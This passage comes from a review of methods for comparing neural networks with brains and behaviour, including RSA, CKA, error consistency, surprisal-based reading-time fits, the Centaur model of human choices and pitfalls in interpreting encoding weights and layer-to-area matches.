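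Real stimuli don't contain a cue copied from the brain data, so the team ran another version with a widely used set of images of faces, bodies and objects, and placed the patches using only the category hierarchy. Patches for living things sat close together, away from those for objects, and patches for faces sat apart from those for bodies. The network that relied on these patches matched human IT as well as a normal network did, whereas random positions gave a significantly lower score. Any property that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could in principle have the same effect.

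This shows that a match between categories is weak evidence about which features a system uses, though Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that confounds produced the scores in published studies. All the images in a category had their patch in the same place, so the patch could reproduce only the distances between categories. Correlating the tables separately for pairs within a category is therefore a useful check. A stronger check is to choose stimuli for which the candidate features predict different distances, since the patch networks scored poorly without the patches.

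### When a few strong features decide the score

Features that vary more contribute more to the distances between responses, so a widely varying feature can outweigh one that matters just as much to what the system does. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks learned both perfectly and used the same kind of readout for each from the last layer before the output. But in that layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

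Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe how this affects RSA. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones. Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent hard features in several ways. For example, a network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking separately for each input being on alone, and the two methods produce different patterns of activity.

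We don't know whether brains have the same bias. If they do, a high RSA score may mostly reflect simple features that any network would learn. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this might help explain why different architectures score so alike. Such a bias in brains would also mean that two people can compute the same hard feature in incompatible forms, so a model could match the brain-to-brain score and still lack that feature.

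The measures differ in how much they neglect weak features. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a dataset. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$ and $k$ is the one replaced, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \cos\theta\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

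where $\theta$ is the Procrustes angle. Suppose a brain area has two features, one with ten times the variance of the other, roughly as in the small networks. A model that has the strong feature and noise in place of the weak one gets a CKA of 100/101, or 0.99. The cosine of the Procrustes angle is 10/11, or 0.91, and the angular score is 0.73. A researcher using CKA would conclude that the model is nearly perfect, although it lacks half of what the area represents.

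Cloos and colleagues showed that synthetic data could score highly on linear regression without encoding the task variables, and they found the same weakness in CKA. In one of the monkey experiments, the animals judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. Synthetic data could reach a CKA score near 1 even though a decoder recovered the cue less well from them than from the real recordings.

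No single threshold defined a good score across measures and datasets. On one dataset, the score at which the synthetic data encoded most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes, this score was about 0.5 on that dataset and about 0.8 on another. On the dataset where the team optimized two measures at once, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the other way round.

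The same neglect of weak features appears in the small networks, which were trained in the ordinary way, so it is not limited to worst-case data built to exploit a measure. A low score is no safer to interpret than a high one. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), networks with very similar representations almost always performed alike, but many networks that performed alike had dissimilar representations.

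A perfect geometric match also does not determine how individual neurons behave. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that similarity scores barely change even after fundamental changes in how a population's neurons are organised by their responses. Claiming that a network has the same kinds of cells as a brain area therefore requires a measure that compares single units.

### Reweighted RSA

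Plain RSA gives every network feature the weight it happens to have. Researchers who don't think those weights mean anything can fit them instead:

$$\hat d_{ij}=\sum_k w_k\,d^{(k)}_{ij},\qquad w_k\ge 0$$

Here $d^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the squared distance between stimuli $i$ and $j$ along feature $k$ alone. In the four-stimulus example, a weight of 1/4 on shape and 4 on colour turns the model's distances of 16, 4 and 20 into 4, 16 and 20, which match the brain's distances exactly. Weighting a squared distance by 1/4 is the same as halving the feature, so each weight is the square of a scaling factor and can't be negative. Reweighted RSA is therefore a fitted mapping again, but a restricted one that stretches or shrinks the chosen features without learning a separate combination for every recording unit.

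It makes sense to allow this because a voxel averages over many neurons, and nobody knows exactly how. Schütt and colleagues simulated fMRI data from one layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, then tried to identify the layer from the data. Analyses that ignored the averaging systematically pointed to the wrong layer, while those that fitted it did much better.

But fitting brings back the need for held-out data, and tables of distances are hard to split. If the researcher holds out random pairs, both stimuli in a held-out pair will also appear in the training pairs, so the split has to hold out whole stimuli. With 40 stimuli in five groups of eight, each test group has 28 pairs, so testing on all five groups covers only 140 of the 780 pairs. The result then depends on how the stimuli were grouped, so Schütt and colleagues repeat the split and correct for the extra variation.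 They also hold out people, because weights fitted to some people may not suit others.

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network architectures with fMRI responses to 62 object images, using such a fit to weight the principal components of the networks' features. All nine predicted IT well after training and fitting. This could mean that the networks had learned similar features, or that reweighting removed the differences between them. Reporting scores before and after fitting helps to distinguish these explanations. In some studies the fit changes little. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* fitted non-negative weights to whole tables and found a similar pattern of results with a plain correlation.

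### How far the choice of measure changes the ranking

Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, with recordings from two frontal areas of the monkey brain. The networks combined three architectures with three activation functions. Linear regression, CKA and Procrustes gave different results for which networks were most like the brain, and for whether most of the networks did better than baselines made by altering the neural data.

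Höfling and colleagues cite a study of vision networks, *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (Soni and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that different measures rank models inconsistently. The July 2026 version, as listed in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), has a title in which conclusions "depend strongly" on the measure.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* considers only the activity relevant to telling categories apart, and compares image by image how strongly each system favours one category over another. By this measure, networks that were better at recognising objects agreed less with V4 and IT, whereas Yamins and colleagues found the opposite using regression. Two systems could agree closely on this measure and poorly on RSA, or the other way round.

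Sometimes the measures agree. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared language models with fMRI from six people who each read 243 sentences. Removing the models' information about word order lowered their ridge regression scores by up to 0.4, flattened the differences in corrected CKA between layers, and increased the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is based on the pairing of stimuli that makes two tables of distances agree best, so it ignores which stimulus is which. In the four-stimulus example, it would indicate a perfect match, since the model and the brain both arrange the stimuli in a 4-by-2 rectangle and differ only in which stimulus sits at which corner. Agreement among such different measures is reassuring, but it concerns one large change to the models, so it doesn't show that the measures would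 rank intact language models in the same order.

Measures that fit no weights usually agree with regression about broad kinds of network. The two seem to disagree most about fine distinctions, so a finding that trained networks beat untrained ones is safer than a finding that one trained network beats another by a few points.

An average of several measures is hard to interpret. In the four-stimulus example, regression gives 1, CKA gives 0.47 and RSA gives −0.04. Their average, 0.48, doesn't describe any property of the two systems, whereas the three separate scores together show that the systems share both features at different strengths. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that a more careful way of combining measures recovered known groups, such as families of vision models and the hierarchy of human visual areas,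 better than any single measure. It still recommends using individual measures to find out which property makes two systems alike. Williams also advises reporting several measures instead of ranking models on a single leaderboard. A study that does so should name its main measure in advance, because with dozens to choose from, a researcher can probably find one that ranks a favoured model first.

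## Linking representations to behaviour

Researchers can also test a network against behaviour, such as which objects people judge to be similar, which pictures they mislabel, how long they spend reading a word, or which gamble they choose. This requires a linking rule, which turns the network's activations or outputs into predicted behaviour. If the rule has free parameters, it is a mapping model, and fitting it can raise the network's score in the same ways as fitting a regression onto voxels. A rule without free parameters still makes assumptions about how people's representations lead to their behaviour.

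Behaviour also carries less information per stimulus than a recording of hundreds of voxels. Choosing one of 16 categories provides at most 4 bits per image, so many different internal representations can produce the same answers.

### Similarity judgements

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses 4.7 million such judgements of 1,854 object images from the THINGS database. To get a network's answer, researchers use its features to compute the similarity of each pair of images, and the image left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) measures the share of answers that match people's, which is 33% for random guessing, and calls it zero-shot accuracy because it involves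 no fitting.

Suppose a layer has one feature for whether an object is alive (+1 or −1) and one for its colour (+2 for brown, −2 for green). A brown dog is then (1, 2), a brown chair (−1, 2) and a green frog (1, −2). If we measure similarity by multiplying matching features and adding the products, the dog and the chair score 3, the dog and the frog −3, and the chair and the frog −5. The dog and the chair are the most similar pair, so the network's odd one out is the frog, although most people would probably choose the chair. Tripling the "alive" feature changes the scores to −5, 5 and −13. The dog and the frog are now the most similar pair, so the network's odd one out becomes the chair.

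Peterson and colleagues were already fitting network features to people's similarity ratings in 2018. The odd-one-out version learns a matrix $W$ that transforms the features $x_i$ of each image:

$$p(i,j\text{ most alike})=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}},\qquad S_{ij}=(Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j)$$

The fit chooses the $W$ that makes people's choices most probable, with a penalty on large weights. As with tables of distances, the split has to hold out whole images, so *Human alignment of neural network representations* divides the images into two separate sets. If the triplets are random and the two sets are equal in size, only one triplet in eight falls entirely within the test set.

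The transformation can correct for any difference in how strongly a network represents each property, and can recombine features. High accuracy after fitting shows that a linear map can recover the properties people judge by, but not that the layer itself arranges objects as people do. So, as with reweighted RSA, a study should report accuracy before and after fitting. Fitting an untrained network in the same way is again a useful control.

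The choice of triplets matters as much as the fit. Three images drawn at random usually come from very different categories, so people can often answer by separating animals from tools or food. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that fitting to such choices emphasises broad categories over finer ones. A transformation that pulled all dogs together could predict most choices correctly while losing the differences between breeds.

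One remedy adds a second objective that preserves the local similarity structure of the original network, meaning which images lie close together. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the resulting features matched people's judgements better and also improved performance on various computer-vision tasks. The method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) fits both people's choices on each triplet and how uncertain they are.

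These methods are useful for building better vision models, but they make the transformed network weaker evidence about people. Its broad categories come partly from human data and its fine distinctions from the original network, so we would learn something new only if it agreed with people on judgements unlike those used for fitting. As with RSA, we can't infer anything about individual units even from perfect agreement, because the predicted choices depend only on similarities between images.

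A single accuracy score doesn't show which properties produced the agreement between a network and people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* treats the network as another participant by generating odd-one-out choices from its features. It then applies the same technique to these choices and to people's to find a set of underlying dimensions for each, and compares the two sets. This can distinguish a network that groups objects by colour from one that groups them by use, even if both match people's choices equally often.

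### Categorisation errors

When the task is to name the object in a picture, the linking rule is a readout, a set of weights that turns features into one score per category. Networks trained to classify images already have a readout. For other networks, researchers train a linear classifier on labelled images. Researchers then compare the network's mistakes with people's, image by image.

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different images, but two very accurate observers will agree on most images whatever they do. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer was right:

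$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if observers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ made their errors independently. If two observers are each right on 80% of images, independent errors would make both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If they agree on 84%, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. In 100 images each observer makes 20 errors, and 12 of these fall on the same images, compared with 4 expected by chance.

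On distorted images designed to be unlike a network's training data, *LAION-C* (2025) found error consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recomputed well-known results with confidence intervals. People still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, but the intervals for individual networks overlapped, so the data did not support ranking them. These intervals are wide when there are few images. With 100 images, an error consistency of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and it takes about 1,000 images to narrow this to 0.44 to 0.56.

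Correcting for accuracy does not completely remove its influence. Suppose a person gets 95% of images right and a network 60%, and the network also fails on every image the person gets wrong. They agree on 65% of images and chance agreement is 59%, so the error consistency is only 0.15, the highest value possible at those accuracies. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found this effect in practice and concluded that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low error consistency between people and networks. Comparing observers of similar accuracy, or reporting the highest possible value alongside the score, exposes the problem.

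Differences in image difficulty can raise error consistency. Suppose half the images are so clear that both observers always get them right, and the other half are so blurred that each gets 60% right, with independent errors. Their overall accuracy is 80% and they agree on 76% of images, which gives an error consistency of 0.25, entirely because both find blurred images harder. Computing the measure separately at each level of blur would give zero for the blurred images. If the effect of blur is part of what a study wants to explain, the 0.25 reflects a real similarity, but almost any system that recognises objects would show it.

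A readout trained on people's answers can learn their mistakes from features that would not otherwise lead to them, which can hide differences between the model and people. The training labels should therefore be the correct categories. Even then, the errors depend on both the features and the readout. Training several readouts on the same features with different images would show how much of the error pattern comes from the features.

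As *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes, kappa also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an aeroplane, they count as agreeing. Comparing their wrong answers is therefore a stricter test of whether the two rely on similar features.

### Reading times

People read unexpected words more slowly. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can link the two through surprisal:

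$$s_t=-\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The usual linking rule assumes that each extra bit adds the same number of milliseconds to reading time. Halving a word's probability therefore adds the same amount of time whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. If reading time depended linearly on probability, the first change would add 500 times as much time as the second.

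The evidence mostly supports a linear relationship between surprisal and reading time. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reviews earlier work, including an analysis by Shain and colleagues of more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, which found that reading time increases linearly with surprisal. It also cites a study that found surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages.

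Word length and frequency are nuisance features here, because long, rare words are slow to read and also tend to have high surprisal. Researchers therefore measure how much adding surprisal to a regression on such simple predictors raises the probability of the observed reading times. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) includes each word's length, frequency and position in the sentence, plus the previous word's length, frequency and reading time, because a difficult word often slows reading of the next one. It computes the gain on held-out data. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) controls for two preceding words and lets every effect differ between readers.

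#### Larger models fit worse

Until about 2022, models that predicted the next word better also gave surprisal values that fitted reading times better. Researchers then found the opposite, first among GPT-2 models and later across a larger set of transformers. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) recounts this reversal and extends the finding from reading times to fMRI. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) still describes the reversal as the pattern within model families. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, raises the possibility that the trend depends on genre.

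One explanation for large models' poorer fit to reading times is that they have learned associations that let them predict rare words and names far better than people can. Those words get a low surprisal, so the regression predicts too short a reading time. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that reading times mostly follow simple statistics of short word sequences, which large models increasingly depart from.

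The control predictors can hide this mismatch. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* reports that adding the frequencies of single words and word pairs improves the fit more when the language model is better at predicting the next word. The frequencies compensate for what surprisal increasingly misses as models improve. Researchers who report only the fit of the full regression could therefore conclude that a large model explains reading well when word frequency accounts for much of the fit. Variance partitioning would show how much of the fit comes from frequency.

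The reversal can be reconciled with the finding, described earlier, that better next-word prediction often goes with higher neural predictivity, because the linking rules differ. Surprisal is one number per word, and the regression can adjust only how many milliseconds each bit adds. An encoding model can choose among thousands of features and reweight them for every voxel. A larger model can therefore match people's expectations less well and still give a regression more features to fit. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that when researchers predict reading from whole vectors of activations, larger models gain mostly by adding dimensions, and untrained networks of the same size reproduce much of the fit.

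#### Testing the slope on different sentences

If researchers fit the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal to the same sentences they want to explain, they can miss that surprisal underpredicts the delay. Garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", lead readers to a wrong interpretation that they must revise at the last word. Suppose this word adds 5 bits of surprisal and slows readers by 80 milliseconds. A regression on these sentences alone would fit 16 milliseconds per bit and reproduce the delay. But if ordinary sentences give a slope of 3 milliseconds per bit, surprisal predicts a delay of only 15 milliseconds.

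*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) applies this control. It estimates the relationship between surprisal and reading time on ordinary filler sentences, then uses it to predict reading times for garden paths. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the same slope would fit both. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, found that surprisal predicts a delay in garden paths but consistently underestimates it. People may therefore do something effortful, such as reanalysing the sentence, that a next-word probability doesn't capture.

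Surprisal depends only on a network's output probabilities, so two networks with different hidden activations can make the same reading-time predictions. A match with human reading times is therefore little evidence about a network's internal representations. A more human-like design does not guarantee a better match either. In the study of fleeting memory, transformers given a human-like memory in which earlier words fade learned language better but predicted reading times worse. Testing the internal computation requires a measure that depends on it. *The Depth of a Prediction* tracks how the surprisal of the word that actually occurs changes from layer to layer, calculates the average depth at which it changes, and compares this depth with reading times.

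### Models fine-tuned on people's choices

Researchers can also remove the separate linking step by training the network itself to predict what people will do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Centaur, built from the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, into a text dataset called Psych-101. They then fine-tuned the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that person so far in the experiment. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the total.

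The score is the average negative log-likelihood ($-\ln p$) of the choices people actually made, so lower is better. On participants kept out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and task-specific cognitive models 0.56. Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models, and it beat them in all but one experiment. It also did better on tasks outside its training data, such as a familiar task with a new cover story and an experiment on logical reasoning.

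#### How much comes from past choices

Centaur predicts each choice after seeing the person's earlier ones, so it can pick up habits, such as alternating between two buttons, that have little to do with the task. The comparison with cognitive models also gives Centaur an advantage in adapting to individuals, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all the training participants. Researchers usually fit such models to each person separately.

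The Centaur paper's noise ceilings show how much a person's earlier choices can contribute to the model's score. In two experiments where a ceiling could be estimated, Centaur scored well above it, because the ceiling assumes that a person's choices are independent of one another. When Centaur was prompted to predict each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models, at about half the ceiling.

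Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with either the task information or the choice history removed. Centaur still beat the cognitive models without the task information, but did worse than them on other tasks without the choice history. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks where Centaur had done best. It still beat the cognitive models on all four without instructions, and on two when the prompt contained only past choices. All these changes made its predictions significantly worse, so it does use the context.

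Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did, and Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't understand instructions. That inference is weak because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do, and the prompt still contained a record of a participant who was plainly not following the order. The tests without instructions are better evidence that much of the fit comes from regularities in the record.

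#### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole sequence. Suppose a person in a two-option task chooses A 55 times, notices that B now gives more reward, and chooses B 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 remaining choices. But if the same rule generates the sequence from its own previous choices, it never switches to B.

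Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur act on its own choices. In a task like the example, it predicted simulated choices better than Llama did but adapted less well when the rewards reversed, and in some runs it never adapted. It also did not reproduce the main effect in the horizon task, where people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, it kept using outdated rules far more often than people do.

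Binz and colleagues had also run such a simulation on the horizon task, and reported that Centaur earned about as much reward as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two results are compatible if Centaur matches people's overall reward but not how their choices change with the number of trials left. Total reward is the weaker test because different strategies can earn the same amount.

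*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found that much smaller models fit Psych-101 about as well as larger ones, and that size helps mainly on tasks outside it. Testing a model on new participants in familiar experiments therefore does little to show whether it has captured something general.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show that Centaur's fit is not unusual. They gave five general-purpose language models reference material about the two-step task, in which one choice leads by chance to one of two further choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the material included the rewards available on the current trial. When these rewards were left out, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. The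 comparison is therefore poor evidence against Centaur.

#### The match with brain data

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's activations to predict fMRI recordings from 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a ridge regression on two scanning blocks and tested it on a third, so the held-out data were contiguous. Centaur predicted the recordings better than Llama at every layer they tested, although its training included no brain data.

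Predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. Participants answered with that hand, so the activations may predict this area because they predict which button the person will press. Centaur also did better than Llama in the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex, where earlier work had found signals related to reward. Adding each choice and reward to the regression as nuisance features would show how much of Centaur's advantage remains after accounting for them. In a second dataset, of people reading unrelated sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average and made no significant difference at any single layer.

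Da Pelo and colleagues argue that such matches are easy to get. They asked language models to write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions at every decision, and the results correlated with the real patterns at 0.86 to 0.93. However, their instructions included an example pattern, and because they computed the correlation across regions, a model could score highly by repeating that pattern at every decision. Centaur's correlations, which peaked at about 0.37, measure how well predictions follow one region's changes from moment to moment, a much harder test. The experiment is a good reason to be wary of correlations across regions, but it doesn't explain Centaur's result.

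#### What the fit can support

Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, that basic limits on human cognition do not constrain it, and that a successful prediction is not an explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that the same procedure could fit almost any data with some regularity in it. A theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, but a language model trained on such results would learn to predict them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's answers in a set of economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. This comparison tests the model as trained, so it does not show what the model could have learned from other data.

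Centaur can still be useful without resembling the mind. Binz and colleagues used it to improve a simple account of how people choose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Under this account, people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the account did not, and found people siding with a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted mix of the two strategies lowered the account's score from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The score measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. They revised the account after inspecting some of the same choices they used to score it, so it needs a test on new participants.

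## Reading the fitted weights, features and layers

Besides reporting a model's score, researchers usually look at which weights are large, which features predict best and which layer matches which brain area, and use these details to draw conclusions about what the brain represents. These conclusions can be wrong even when the score is sound.

### What a weight measures

Suppose a researcher wants to decode whether a person is looking at a cat or a dog. Voxel 1 responds as $s+n$, where $s$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and $n$ is noise with the same variance as $s$. Voxel 2 responds only to the noise, as $n$. The best decoder gives the voxels weights of +1 and −1, which cancels the noise and recovers the category perfectly. A map of the absolute weights would mark the two voxels as equally informative, although voxel 2 on its own carries no information about the animal.

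Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a weight measures what a predictor adds given all the others, not what it predicts by itself. A decoder's weights therefore don't show where the information lies. Testing each voxel separately gives the right map here, since voxel 1 correlates with the category at 0.71 and voxel 2 at 0. But this method would miss information that exists only in a combination of voxels. The usual compromise is to train a separate decoder on each small patch of cortex and map its accuracy.

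The weights of an encoding model can also mislead about which stimulus properties drive a voxel. Suppose a voxel responds as $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated properties of the stimulus, and the network has ten units that carry $a$ and one that carries $b$. The ten weights on $a$ have to add up to about 1, and ridge regression makes each about 0.1 because an even split minimises the sum of their squares. The unit that carries $b$ gets a weight of about 1. Ranking the units by weight would suggest that $b$ matters far more, although the voxel responds to both equally.

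Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero, creates a different distortion. Any of the ten identical units would fit the data equally well, so lasso may give one of them the whole weight and the others nothing. If the units are only nearly identical, noise in the data can determine which one gets the weight.

Irrelevant features can also get large weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider a voxel that responds only to faces, fitted with a model whose features describe everything except faces. If some of those features together track the settings in which faces appear, the regression will use them. They recommend interpreting only a model's accuracy, not its weights. A less drastic option is to add up the contributions of correlated units before comparing them, which would give $a$ and $b$ equal importance in the example. Refitting on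 different stimuli reveals weights that depend on chance, but it doesn't help with the noise-cancelling voxel, which would get its weight of −1 every time.

### What a successful feature set shows

Kriegeskorte and Douglas, borrowing a term from Diedrichsen, use "feature fallacy" for the broader inference that a brain area encodes a set of features because those features predict its responses. Other feature sets would have made the same predictions, since rotating the features doesn't change what a ridge regression predicts. Suppose one model has the features $2a$ and $b$, where $a$ is whether an object is alive and $b$ is its size, and the two are unrelated and vary equally. A second model has the features $(2a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(2a-b)/\sqrt2$. The first of these is highest for large living things and the second for small living things, and they correlate at 0.6. The two models give identical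 predictions for every voxel at every penalty, so accurate predictions don't show whether the area represents life and size separately or in these blends.

Features can predict voxel responses even when their format differs from the brain's. One simulation treated the numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli, their 17 binary digits as voxels and their five decimal digits as model features. The researchers fitted linear regressions on 90% of the numbers and predicted the binary patterns for the rest. On average, the correct pattern ranked at the 70th percentile for closeness to the prediction among the 10,000 test numbers, compared with the 50th expected by chance. Binary notation does not contain decimal digits, but the two codes are systematically related. For example, the leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 up, so a large first decimal digit predicts it.

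The simulation addressed a common argument in research on word meaning. In 2016, Fernandino and colleagues predicted brain responses to words with 61% accuracy from people's ratings of five attributes (colour, motion, sound, shape and action). They suggested that the areas involved combine sensory and motor information. But an area that encoded how often words occur together in text could give a similar result, because those statistics correlate with the ratings. The prediction does rule out an arbitrary relationship between the area's code and the ratings.

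The researchers count two codes as the same only if their features match one to one, as they would if each decimal digit were replaced by a letter. By that standard, binary and decimal are different codes, even though both use a digit's position to mark its size. When letters replaced the digits, the regression decoded the numbers perfectly, so the gap between 70% and perfect decoding was a clue that the formats differed. With brain data, the corresponding gap is between the model's score and the noise ceiling, so interpreting it requires a trustworthy estimate of that ceiling.

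Kriegeskorte and Douglas also describe a single-model-significance fallacy, treating significant predictions from one model as evidence for that model. A significant linear correlation shows that two variables are related, but not that the relationship is linear. Similarly, successfully predicting a brain area with a network shows that the area carries information about the stimuli, which we usually knew already. The rival models in a comparison should come from competing theories. Beating a baseline nobody believes in, such as a model of letter shapes in an area concerned with meaning, gives little evidence about which theory of meaning is right.

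### Matching layers to brain areas

The most influential use of fitted mappings has been to compare the order of a network's layers with the order of processing in the brain. In vision, early layers best predict early areas and late layers best predict inferior temporal cortex (IT). Several language studies report a similar progression, with deeper layers best predicting areas further from the senses. Many language studies also find that middle layers predict the brain best overall. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found support for this "intermediate-layer advantage", which it linked to evidence that middle layers hold richer and more general features. However, 22 of the 25 studies used encoding models, so a bias in the regression could affect nearly all of them.

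Such patterns can have other causes. Every area has a best layer even when the layers barely differ, so a map of best layers will always show some arrangement. Canatar and colleagues found that early layers can predict V1 well mainly because of their eigenvalues. The profile across layers can also reverse when researchers change how they split the data.

#### Three languages, one story

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* tested the idea on fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. The team used multilingual BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They fitted a ridge regression from each of its 12 layers to each of 416 brain regions, holding out one scanning run at a time.

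In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they fit the brain data, although the layers' representations became steadily less similar (measured with CKA) the further apart the layers were. Early layers fit best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal areas for English and in occipital areas, which mainly process vision, for French. Resampling the participants gave the same best layer in about 90% of regions, so these differences were not just noise. But regions with a stable best layer in one language were no more likely to have one in another. A map of best layers can therefore be reproducible and still depend on the particular recording, translation or group of listeners.

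The team then tested two explanations for the profile of scores across layers. If prediction drives the match with the brain, the profile should follow surprisal, which they computed at each layer by hiding one token at a time. If compression drives it, the profile should follow intrinsic dimension. Surprisal fell from layer to layer and dropped sharply at the last one, while intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10. Neither curve resembled the score profile. The paper describes that profile as U-shaped but also reports that the middle layers did best, so the shape is probably an inverted U.

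The surprisal test is weak because the team applied BERT's final prediction step to every layer, although training had fitted that step only to the last. We would expect this choice to cause some of the sharp drop at the end. The intrinsic dimension result conflicts with the close match to fMRI scores that Cheng and colleagues found, possibly because BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave their models far more context. BERT's middle layers may have had too little text to build abstract representations.

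The correlations were also tiny. Averaged over large brain networks, they never exceeded 0.038, or about 0.14% of the variance, so real differences between layers would be hard to detect. The study is good evidence against a fixed correspondence between layers and brain areas, but weak evidence that the layers are interchangeable. When the comparison was repeated in English with two left-to-right models, GPT-2's layers differed little, while those of Mistral, a larger model, differed more but only in some regions. Neither model showed a progression from lower to higher areas.

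The paper suggests that much of the score comes from information about word meaning that every layer retains, because FastText, a set of static word vectors, predicted brain data as well as BERT or better. Context still contributed something. In a joint regression on BERT's input vectors and its last layer, the last layer explained unique variance in 46 regions, while the input vectors did so in none.

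#### An asymmetry that appears during training

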